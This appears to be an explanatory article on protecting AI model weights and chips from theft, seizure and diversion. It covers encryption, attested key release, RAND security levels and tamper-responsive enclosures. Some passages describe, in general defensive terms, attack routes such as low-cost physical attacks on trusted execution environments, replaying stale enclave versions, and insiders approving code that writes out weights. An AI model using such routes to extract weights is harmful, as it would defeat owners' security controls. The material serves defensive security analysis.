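# Making stolen AI models and chips worthless: deterrence by denial

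## Theft, seizure and deterrence by denial

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to gain anything, rather than by threatening punishment. In artificial intelligence, it refers to proposals for locking model weights and the chips that run the models, the two things a rival would most want to take. Anyone who took them would have a file that no machine can open or a chip that doesn't work. Many of these locks are still designs or laboratory prototypes, though chipmakers already sell hardware with some of the components built in.

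Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them and suitable chips can run the model. A thief who copies the file containing the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not discover the theft for years. The copy spares the thief the expense of training. The US research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, its structure before training, but RAND thinks a thief might infer that from the weights.

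An AI chip is a processor, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU, built to train and run AI models. Smugglers have to carry chips across a border, while model weights can be copied over a network. Each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, so a lock on chips can fail occasionally and still limit the total gained through smuggling. There is less room for error in locking weights, because a single unlocked copy can serve any number of machines.

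### How weights and chips go missing

Hackers or insiders can copy a model's weights. RAND identified 38 ways to get at them, from stealing passwords to bribing employees, and found that attackers had used the vast majority of these in the real world. It also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Google has a better reputation for security than most companies, but one of its engineers took more than 500 documents on chip design, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Small groups of outsiders can also get in. Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI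 using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), though breaking into a company does not necessarily give attackers its weights.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms obtained an access key that let them query Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody had accessed the weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own account. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model. Much of the work on locks is meant to let owners disable a copied file, as they can cancel an access key.

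Seizure differs from data theft because the attacker also gets the machine. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover among its attack vectors. It also considers models that a separate organization runs on its own premises, which the developer never controlled. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret, but it warns that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have used state power on their own soil. An attacker who controls the building has time to open the machine and probe what is inside, so a lock meant to work after a seizure has to withstand this.

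Diversion means moving legally sold chips to a user or country not allowed to have them, and it requires no break-in. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the limits have changed several times. "Theft" is an awkward word for diversion because the original seller may well have been paid in full, in which case the only loss is the exporting government's control over who uses the chips. Because diverted chips are first sold legally, a lock against diversion has to go into every chip sold, including those of customers who never break a rule.

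### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment* (1959) and developed the distinction in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He was writing about the defense of the West against the Soviet Union. In his account, a potential aggressor considers the value of the prize, how the defender might respond, the losses each response would inflict, and how likely the attack is to succeed anyway. Punishment, such as nuclear retaliation, deters mainly by raising the losses the aggressor expects, while denial, such as stationing troops able to hold the territory, deters mainly by lowering the aggressor's chance of taking it.

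For theft, a simple version of the same reckoning fits on one line:

expected gain = p × (V − B) − C − q × F

p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the value of the asset in working order, and C is the cost of the attempt. B, the break cost, is what the thief must spend to make a locked asset usable. The last term multiplies the chance of punishment, q, by its severity, F. Suppose V is 100, p is 0.5, C is 10, and there is no lock or punishment. The thief expects to gain 40. Better guards that cut p to 0.2 reduce the expected gain to 10, so the theft is still profitable. With the original guards, a lock that costs 90 to break turns the gain into an expected loss of 5. If B is larger than V, the thief will not break the lock, and the first term is zero.

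Punishment looks weak here, mainly because q is small, and it is hard to threaten an attacker who can't be identified. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

That leaves denial, which defenders can pursue in two ways. They can make theft hard with guards, access controls and monitoring, which lowers p and raises C, or they can make the stolen goods useless, which raises B. RAND's study covers the first. It mentions planning for the case where a model does get out as important, but leaves it outside its scope. Decryption tied to particular hardware, chips that need a license and enclosures that erase their own keys all belong to the part the study leaves out.

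Deterrence depends on what the thief believes beforehand, so a secret lock may prevent the use of stolen goods but will not discourage the theft. The cost of breaking a lock also differs between attackers. RAND points out that a state which already maintains the tools and teams for an attack pays far less to use them again than a newcomer would pay to start from scratch. A published figure for this cost may therefore be about right for a criminal group but much too high for an intelligence agency.

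### How hard theft is today

If developers could reliably keep states out, there would be less need to spoil what states might take. RAND's study offers the usual yardstick. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, it defined five security levels for weights, each by the kind of attacker that a system could likely stop:

- **SL1**: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- **SL2**: most opportunistic efforts by professionals who put moderate work into the target.
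- **SL3**: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4**: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, of a kind the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5**: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions.

The step from SL3 to SL5 matters most for rivalry between states. At SL3, a company cuts the number of people with access to the weights, requires those who still have access to use software that hinders copying, and keeps two independent layers of security. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 is meant to stop an attacker with a dedicated team that tailors its research to one target, an operation that even the most advanced states mount infrequently.

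On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the rating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has closely examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

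Anthropic's objection has some force, because an assessor who cannot look inside a company may miss controls that exist or give credit for controls that work badly. The exact rating therefore deserves only moderate trust. But the dispute seems to be about whether the two companies reach level 3 or fall slightly short of it, and nobody in it puts them at level 4. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. The report adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets that bar, according to ai.rud.is. It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights, but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

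Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, named after its "AI Safety Levels", is different from RAND's SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. According to its list of policy changes, the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, while the new text excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is supposed to thwart insider threats, so a company could fully satisfy ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. This may be part of what Rosen meant.

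The gap looks unlikely to close soon. According to the FAR.AI talk, developers were not on track even to have the option of deploying SL5. Anthropic has promised "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this promise in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) and considers it useful but far from enough for the wider risks of automated AI research. Rosen's list of what stronger protection would take includes cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such steps could slow model development, and a company that sells access to its model over the internet cannot isolate it completely.

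Anthropic also expects stealing model weights to become more attractive. Its August report argues that each legitimate or semi-legitimate way of getting at a model's abilities is becoming harder, as companies verify customers more tightly and guard against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The argument seems right to us as far as it goes, and it implies that any estimate of how much theft a lock will deter should account for the price and availability of lawful access.

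### Encryption, signatures and nonces

Nearly all the locks rely on a few cryptographic techniques. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, typically a number 128 or 256 bits long, can read it. Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk, and encryption in transit protects it as it moves between machines. RAND calls for best-effort encryption of weights at SL1, and adds encrypted transport and a dedicated key management system at SL2. These measures defeat a thief who takes a disk or taps a cable. They stop helping once the model runs, because the chip needs the unencrypted weights for its calculations, and an intruder on that machine may be able to read them too.

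Encryption in use is meant to close this gap by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, which is designed to keep out the machine's owner and operating system. The usual method is confidential computing. RAND includes it only from SL4, "when available".

Encrypting a model's weights makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but the key is far smaller than the weights and can be copied out much faster. RAND counts the size of frontier models, which runs to terabytes, as an advantage for the defender. A two-terabyte file takes 23 days to transfer through a connection capped at one megabyte a second, whereas a 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and transfers at once. Encryption may therefore gain very little if people can read or copy the key, so the more serious designs try to keep it inside hardware from which no employee can extract it.

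A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the signer and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message. The signer creates the signature with a private key, which stays secret, and others check it with the matching public key, which anyone may have. A chip can use signatures to tell a real permission from a forged one, and a distant server can use them to check a chip's statement about what it is.

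Signatures alone don't stop someone from recording an old permission and replaying it, because its signature stays valid. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip picks a new number, say 4711, and sends it with its request. The issuer signs a reply containing 4711, and the chip accepts only a reply with that number. Next month the chip picks a different number, so it rejects the recorded reply.

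All of this depends on the cryptography remaining secure. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies urged a move to post-quantum methods as soon as possible. Those methods mainly replace the mathematics behind signatures and key exchange. A lock that checks signatures with a method permanently fixed in the chip could therefore become insecure over time, while one that accepts updates needs a secure way to receive them.

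The published mechanisms put these parts together differently:

| Mechanism | What becomes useless | What triggers it | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested key release | A copied file of weights | A machine fails to prove that it runs approved hardware and software | The owner of the weights, or a key service acting for the owner |
| Tamper response | A seized server and the secrets in it | Sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure | The device itself, in memory that it erases |
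| Model locking | A copied model on the wrong hardware | The secret key or the authorized chip is missing | The model's owner, or the authorized chip |
| Offline license with an off-switch | A smuggled or seized chip | The license runs out and no new one arrives | Whoever issues licenses, such as the chipmaker or a regulator |
| Location verification with remote shutdown | A chip outside its permitted area | A location check fails | Whoever runs the checks and can order the shutdown |

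## Decrypting model weights only on verified hardware

Attested key release means sending the decryption key for a model's weights only to a machine that has proved what hardware and software it uses. The proof is a remote attestation, a statement that a chip signs and a distant server can check. The aim is to keep the key where no employee can copy it.

The decryption key goes into a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is the protected part of the processor in confidential computing. Homomorphic encryption would avoid decrypting the weights at all, because it allows calculations directly on encrypted data. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which rules it out for large models.

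### From encrypted file to running model

The steps below follow *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic. It presents a reference design and a list of risks, but doesn't describe how Anthropic runs its own models. The owner of the weights has to trust somebody at each step.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. Any copy from before this step is still readable, so the owner has to trust everyone who handled the model during training and whoever keeps the backups.
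2. A server starts a TEE and loads a small program into it, whose job is to fetch, decrypt and run a model. The program contains no secrets, and outsiders may read its code. The owner has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer to have made the isolation work.
3. The chip computes fingerprints of the program and the software beneath it, and signs a report containing them. The report also carries a public key that the TEE has just created, while the matching private key stays inside. The owner has to trust the manufacturer to have kept its signing keys secret, since anyone who had them could forge a report.
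4. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. The owner has to trust whoever runs the service and whoever can change the list.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's new public key and sends it. The server passes the message along without being able to read it. Here the owner relies on the cryptography and on the people who implemented it.
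6. The TEE opens the message, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. The owner has to trust the people who wrote, reviewed and compiled the program, because it now has the complete model in readable form.

The new public key in the report serves as a nonce, because someone who replays last month's report gets back a message that only last month's private key can decrypt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not count the company that owns the server as a trusted party, even though it starts the TEE and carries all its messages. They assume that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the storage and the network. This makes the method interesting for models that run on somebody else's premises.

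*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8320E), demonstrates a similar sequence on an Intel processor in Microsoft's cloud, using an encrypted model and sample health data. An Intel service checks the chip's report and issues a signed token. The program in the TEE sends the token to a key broker, which checks it against its own policy and then requests the decryption key from a separate key store. The key store applies a second, independent policy, so a careless edit to the broker's policy won't necessarily release the key.

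Intel designed the chip, runs the service that checks it and wrote the broker software, so an owner who copied the demonstration exactly would rely on one company for all three. Knoll also works at Intel. The demonstration doesn't use a GPU, and adding one is the harder part.

### Joining the processor to the GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a large model happens on GPUs, which are physically separate from the server's main processor, the CPU. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU does little to protect the weights if they then travel to the GPU unencrypted.

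The simplest solution would be a GPU with a complete TEE. The key service would release the key directly to the GPU, and the CPU would forward encrypted weights that it could not read. Nvidia's current chips also need a TEE on the CPU. Both chips produce attestation reports. Once the reports pass verification, the chips set up an encrypted channel. The CPU's TEE then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them over the channel.

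For GPUs without any such feature, an engineer can give the CPU's TEE exclusive access to the GPU, blocking all other programs on the server. The weights still travel unencrypted between the CPU and GPU, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight".

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but leaves its memory unencrypted. It also leaves NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs, unprotected. A frontier model is too big for a single GPU, so owners who want protection have to route data between H100s through the CPU. Linking several single-GPU machines this way limits transfers to about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without protection.

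Chrapek and colleagues reported that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts both the memory and the links, but they could not find a cloud company offering it in a protected configuration. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With protection switched on, traffic between GPUs slowed by roughly 10 to 18%, as one would expect if the chips were encrypting it.

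The evidence that GPU memory is encrypted is weaker. Asad and Grunseid state that the weights stay encrypted there, but their list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the connections and the command channel. They also assumed the security guarantee holds and measured only the overhead it adds. An owner worried about attackers who can open the machine would want stronger evidence that the memory is encrypted.

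### The price in speed and money

If protection halved the speed of a model, few companies would use it. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models from the same disks on one server with eight B200s, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, with protection on and off. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they report their bad results along with the good ones. The B200 figures below are theirs, and the Intel and H100 figures come from Chrapek and colleagues.

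| Hardware | Model and setting | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel CPU | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5–11% |
| One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
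| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

The encryption itself takes little computing, and most of the slowdown comes from waiting. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection because the chips encrypt the command channel too. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Sending the commands to the GPU in one bundle removes most of the delay.

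Standard serving software also copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Protection forces the GPU to stop and wait for the copy, which explains the loss of 34 to 39%. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated the loss by moving the copying to a separate thread. The popular serving programs did not yet include this change by default, so a company that simply turns protection on may greatly overestimate the slowdown it requires.

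Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters, and GPUs that share its calculations must constantly exchange results. Using four GPUs instead of eight cut the slowdown from about 3% to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed. Encryption slows short answers more because the GPUs exchange the most data while the model reads the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

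At a fixed hourly rent, a 3% loss of speed makes each token about 3% more expensive, while a 39% loss makes it 64% more expensive. Chrapek and colleagues also found that, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, renting a protected H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per million tokens as renting a protected Intel CPU when the machine handled few requests at once. The costs were equal at batches of 128 requests. The result favors Intel, which supported the research and supplied hardware, but it has little bearing on frontier models, which need GPUs anyway.

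Protection slows training more. On eight B200s, each training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a 43-billion-parameter model with a different design. When the 41-billion-parameter model used a more compact number format, each step took 24% longer, a figure that Asad and Grunseid leave out of their headline range of 10 to 13%. If cost rises in proportion to time, a 10 to 13% slowdown would add roughly $8 million to $10 million to a training run that cost $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4.

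Even this may be too low, because all the tests took place inside one server. Frontier training links thousands of GPUs across many servers and depends on direct transfers between them, which Nvidia's protected mode currently blocks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. Speed therefore no longer looks like a good reason to refuse protection for a model that fits on one server, but whether it is a good reason during training remains an open question. This matters because training produces the weights, and if a thief takes a readable copy from the training cluster, later protections won't affect that copy.

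### Three thefts from one server

Suppose a company runs a two-terabyte model on a server with eight protected GPUs and keeps its key service in another building.

A thief who copies the server's disk gets two terabytes of encrypted weights and the loading program, which was never secret. The disk may also hold the key to the weights, but that key is encrypted under a second key that stays with the key service. The thief can't run the model with these files alone. In the earlier formula, the break cost B is now the cost of defeating the encryption or getting the key some other way.

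A thief who unplugs and steals the running server gets the same disk. The readable weights and the key were in working memory, which loses its contents without power. But the thief also has a genuine machine that can still produce a valid report, since attestation doesn't check who has the machine. The report includes an identifier for the machine, so the company can remove it from the approved list if somebody notices the theft in time. If nobody does, and the key service accepts outside connections, the thief may get a working model to query. Extracting the weights would still require an attack on the TEE itself, such as TEE.fail, which attacks the physical hardware.

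In the worst case, an employee who can approve code steals the weights without breaking in. The employee adds a program to the approved list, and that program decrypts the weights and writes them out. The chip accurately reports that it is running the program, and the key service finds the program on the list and releases the key. The employee gets a complete, readable copy of the model even though every part of the system worked correctly.

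Hardware can't fix this because it can't distinguish a good approval from a bad one. The company can require several people, ideally from different organizations, to approve each change. It can also use a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the reviewed code and confirm that the result matches the approved program exactly. That stops an insider from changing the code after the review, but it doesn't help if the reviewers are corrupt or miss something. Sophisticated insiders are the threat that attested key release handles worst, and Anthropic's current security standard leaves them out of its scope.

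### Failures without a burglar or a traitor

Approved software can leak the weights by accident. The program in the TEE has to read requests from outside, and a mistake in how it reads them could let an attacker take it over. The TEE also runs other people's code, possibly including an operating system and a machine-learning library such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights. Attestation establishes that the approved program is running, not that it is free of such flaws.

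An owner who replaces a flawed version of the program must also remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start it and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and say the result could be devastating. The removal seems easy to forget, since a company hurrying to publish a fix will naturally concentrate on the new version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small and general, so that it seldom needs changing and the list stays short.

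The key service is the other obvious target. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice and often supports attestation directly. But somebody who takes over the owner's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit the rules for releasing the key and grant themselves the key, so the encryption protects the weights no better than the administrator's password does. The cloud company could technically do all of this too.

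An owner can run the key service on a separate machine instead. This removes the cloud company's control, but the owner must then build the service securely and check attestations correctly. A mistake in that check would let a malicious program pass as an approved one. The strictest version puts the key service inside a TEE too, so the key never exists outside one. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. Some current products make it awkward because their enclaves have no permanent storage. For especially dangerous models, the owner can also turn on the key service only when a server needs to load the weights.

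A third weakness comes from mixed fleets. Chrapek and colleagues noted that Nvidia supports confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell but not on older chips such as the A100. A company that keeps using its older GPUs has to run the model on them with weaker protection, and a sensible thief will target those machines. If 95 of 100 servers release the key only to a verified TEE and the other five keep readable weights in ordinary memory, the weights are only about as secure as those five servers. A fleet that mixes Hopper and Blackwell has a milder version of the problem, because only the Blackwell machines encrypt the links between GPUs.

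Owners could run their best models only on protected servers and older models elsewhere, but a company short of chips on a busy day could then no longer move its best model to whichever servers are free. There is no public count of how many of the leading developers' servers use these protections, so the size of the gap in protection is hard to judge.

### Keeping the ciphertext for later

A thief who copies an encrypted model may keep it until they can decrypt it. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. It was addressing the owners of classified and military systems and did not mention AI weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed the same risk for weights in June 2025.

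The NSA's phrase "significant threat" refers to both recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government and the older worry about quantum computers. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. By December 4 the government had still not named the affected algorithms, according to Soghoian (2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* also notes that some people were confusing the disclosures with separate research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on November 30.

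Systems like these normally encrypt the weights with AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) explains that a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which use pairs of public and private keys. Researchers expect quantum computers to weaken AES much less. A thief who has only the encrypted file would therefore need a breakthrough against AES, or a later break-in at the key service while it still has the key. For models that nobody uses any more, the owner can remove the second risk by destroying the keys.

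The delivery of the key is more exposed. In the NIST draft, the key broker can protect its reply with the TEE's public RSA key. A thief who copied the file and recorded that delivery would need to break only RSA and the connection's encryption, not AES. Owners can switch the delivery to post-quantum methods without changing the stored weights, but this doesn't protect deliveries that somebody has already recorded.

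A break in the signature method would be more urgent, because an attacker who could forge a chip's signature could immediately pass off any computer as a verified one and request the key from a working key service. The NSA notes that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code on which a chip's signatures rely, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that the hardware may need costly replacement. An AI company could have to remove a whole generation of otherwise working GPUs from the approved list.

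Stored weights also lose value while the thief waits to decrypt them. Segal says the usual assumption is that quantum computers will be able to break today's public-key methods in five to ten years, and thinks AI's mathematical results may shorten the time left to prepare. If, for illustration, a model loses half its value every year, it is worth 3% of the original after five years and 0.1% after ten. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 100, the attempt cost 10 and the chance of success was one half. If the thief has to wait five years, the same theft loses more than 8 on average, even if breaking the encryption by then costs nothing.

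Some of the value does not fade like this. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so ten years later, although by then other models may offer the same help for free. Old weights might also reveal private training data, or design choices that the company still uses. The effort needed to steal the weights also varies widely between attackers. A commercial rival would have to plan the whole operation to get weights that will probably be obsolete by the time it can use them. An intelligence agency that is already inside the company's network for other reasons would need little more than storage space, and may take the file in case it proves useful.

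## Physical attacks and enclosures that erase keys when opened

Someone who seizes a server can work on the hardware undisturbed, unlike a thief who breaks in over the network. Chipmakers design trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly to resist hostile software, and their security guarantees exclude most physical attacks. The main published defense is tamper response, in which an enclosure detects an attempt to open it and erases the keys inside. Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices this way for decades, but tamper response for AI chips is still a proposal.

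### What the chipmakers promise

A TEE protects a customer's data from a cloud provider only if the provider doesn't physically attack the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protection for virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server), states this assumption. Customers don't have to trust the software the provider uses to divide up the server, but they must trust the provider, which physically holds the machine, not to attack the chip while it runs. This assumption fails after a seizure because the adversary then holds the machine.

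Intel's technical paper on memory encryption (Intel, 2026) lists the protections its chips provide. Against software attacks, they keep data secret, detect changes to it and reject old data that an attacker replays. Against physical attacks, Intel promises only "partial" secrecy and no protection from replay. One of the encryption's two modes does not detect changes made by physical attacks, and the other provides only partial detection. Secrecy is partial because the encryption protects against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, but not against someone who can watch it change, which anyone who has seized a running server can do for as long as they like.

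Nvidia's position is less clear. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts "basic physical attacks" within the scope of Nvidia's protections and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside it, but doesn't define the boundary between them. Its example of a basic attack is eavesdropping on the connections between chips or on main memory. But Nvidia leaves the protection of main memory to the CPU maker. Intel promises only partial secrecy there, and AMD puts physical attacks out of scope altogether. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper could easily expect more protection than the complete server provides.

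### TEE.fail and the attacks around it

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on the latest Intel and AMD TEEs. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attack requires physical access to the machine and equipment that costs under $1,000. The researchers recovered secret keys from both companies' systems, including attestation keys, which let an attacker forge a chip's reports.

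TEE.fail also undermines trust in Nvidia's GPU attestation, because Nvidia's protection depends on a TEE in the CPU. An attacker could run an AI workload without protection while the attestation reports show it as protected. This is a serious problem for attested key release, which relies on these reports.

Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had become public shortly before TEE.fail. The equipment cost less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). Both worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer type, so data-center owners can't assume that newer machines are safe.

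In September 2026, a different group disclosed another low-cost attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They showed that it can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD systems, and that it can forge attestation reports on Intel's. The weakness they identify is a lack of "freshness", meaning that a processor can verify that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are current. A nonce solves this problem for messages, but memory encryption in these systems has no equivalent, which the group attributes to the need to handle large cloud workloads. Intel had listed the same gap in its own paper five months earlier.

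Intel and AMD both replied to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research did not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD "does not plan to provide mitigations", for the same reason. AMD had given the same answer to another group's physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

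The chipmakers' position is defensible as a description of what they sell. *AMD SEV-SNP* treats the attacks as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside what chipmakers promise to prevent. But chipmakers can still fix flaws outside that promise. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access and fell outside its stated scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

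TEE.fail is harder to fix. According to the paper *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), a proper repair for TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changes to the memory-encryption hardware inside the CPU, so owners of existing servers cannot simply install it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive, and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

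Neither of two changes announced in late 2026 clearly stops physical attacks. Intel plans to phase out SGX, its older TEE technology, in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail and DDRop work against TDX too. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The article shows a Versal Gen 2, which is not a data-center GPU, and protection on the chip would not cover memory elsewhere on the board.

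For now, the practical advice is to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks require physical access, so machines in well-guarded data centers resist them better, and it proposes that an organization endorse such machines. This is sensible against a dishonest technician but offers little protection once an adversary has taken the building.

### A remote thief and a seized server

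The server in the previous section has eight protected GPUs and a key service in another building. A thief who breaks in over the network may gain complete control of the server's software, but still faces the defenses that chipmakers promise against software attacks. To use a physical attack like TEE.fail, the thief would have to get into the server's building or bribe somebody who works there. Either would add to the cost of the attempt and the risk of discovery.

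An army that has occupied the data center already has physical access to the machines. It can bring in specialists and equipment, work without interruption, practice on the less valuable machines first, and try again after a failure. A model that runs on a foreign customer's premises may face similar attacks without any fighting.

The published $1,000 covers parts but not the skill to use them. If specialists' time added $1 million, an illustrative figure, the break cost (B in the earlier formula) would still be under 2% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Protection this cheap to break would hardly affect a state's decision to seize the machine.

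If attackers seize machines openly, the owner will probably notice in time to take them off the approved list. Removing them does not protect the secrets already on the machines, including the readable weights in the memory of any server that is still running.

Secret tampering is worse in this respect because the machine stays on the key service's list of the owner's machines, and the service may release a key in response to a false report. A key service that accepts any genuine chip, instead of only machines on such a list, is even more exposed because an attacker could use an attestation key leaked from any of those chips.

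### Seals and enclosures

A tamper-evident seal shows afterwards that somebody has opened a device, while a tamper-responsive enclosure detects the opening and responds immediately. The difference matters a great deal when a data center is seized, because someone who tampers with a machine in secret has to worry about the next inspection, but an army that has captured the site doesn't expect one.

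Tamper-responsive enclosures are already used in hardware security modules, devices that store cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. The US government certifies these devices under the FIPS 140-3 standard, whose highest rating is level 4. A level 4 device keeps its secret keys in protected, battery-powered memory and deletes them if sensors detect tampering with the enclosure.

A key is small, which makes it easy to steal but also lets a device erase it almost instantly. If the attacker can't reach another copy of the key, the encrypted model becomes unreadable. The device must also clear any unencrypted weights from working memory, for example by cutting the power.

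Proposals to put AI chips in enclosures like these come mainly from two reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In this design, a Secure Enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory, and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The main purpose is to let countries or companies prove that they are following agreed rules, but the enclosure would also protect model weights.

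A thin conducting track in the walls of the enclosure can be used to detect an opening. Its electrical properties are measured continuously, and a hole or cut changes them. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures, radiation, laser light or supply voltages, since an attacker may try to disable the device before opening it. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that no single sensor becomes the obvious target.

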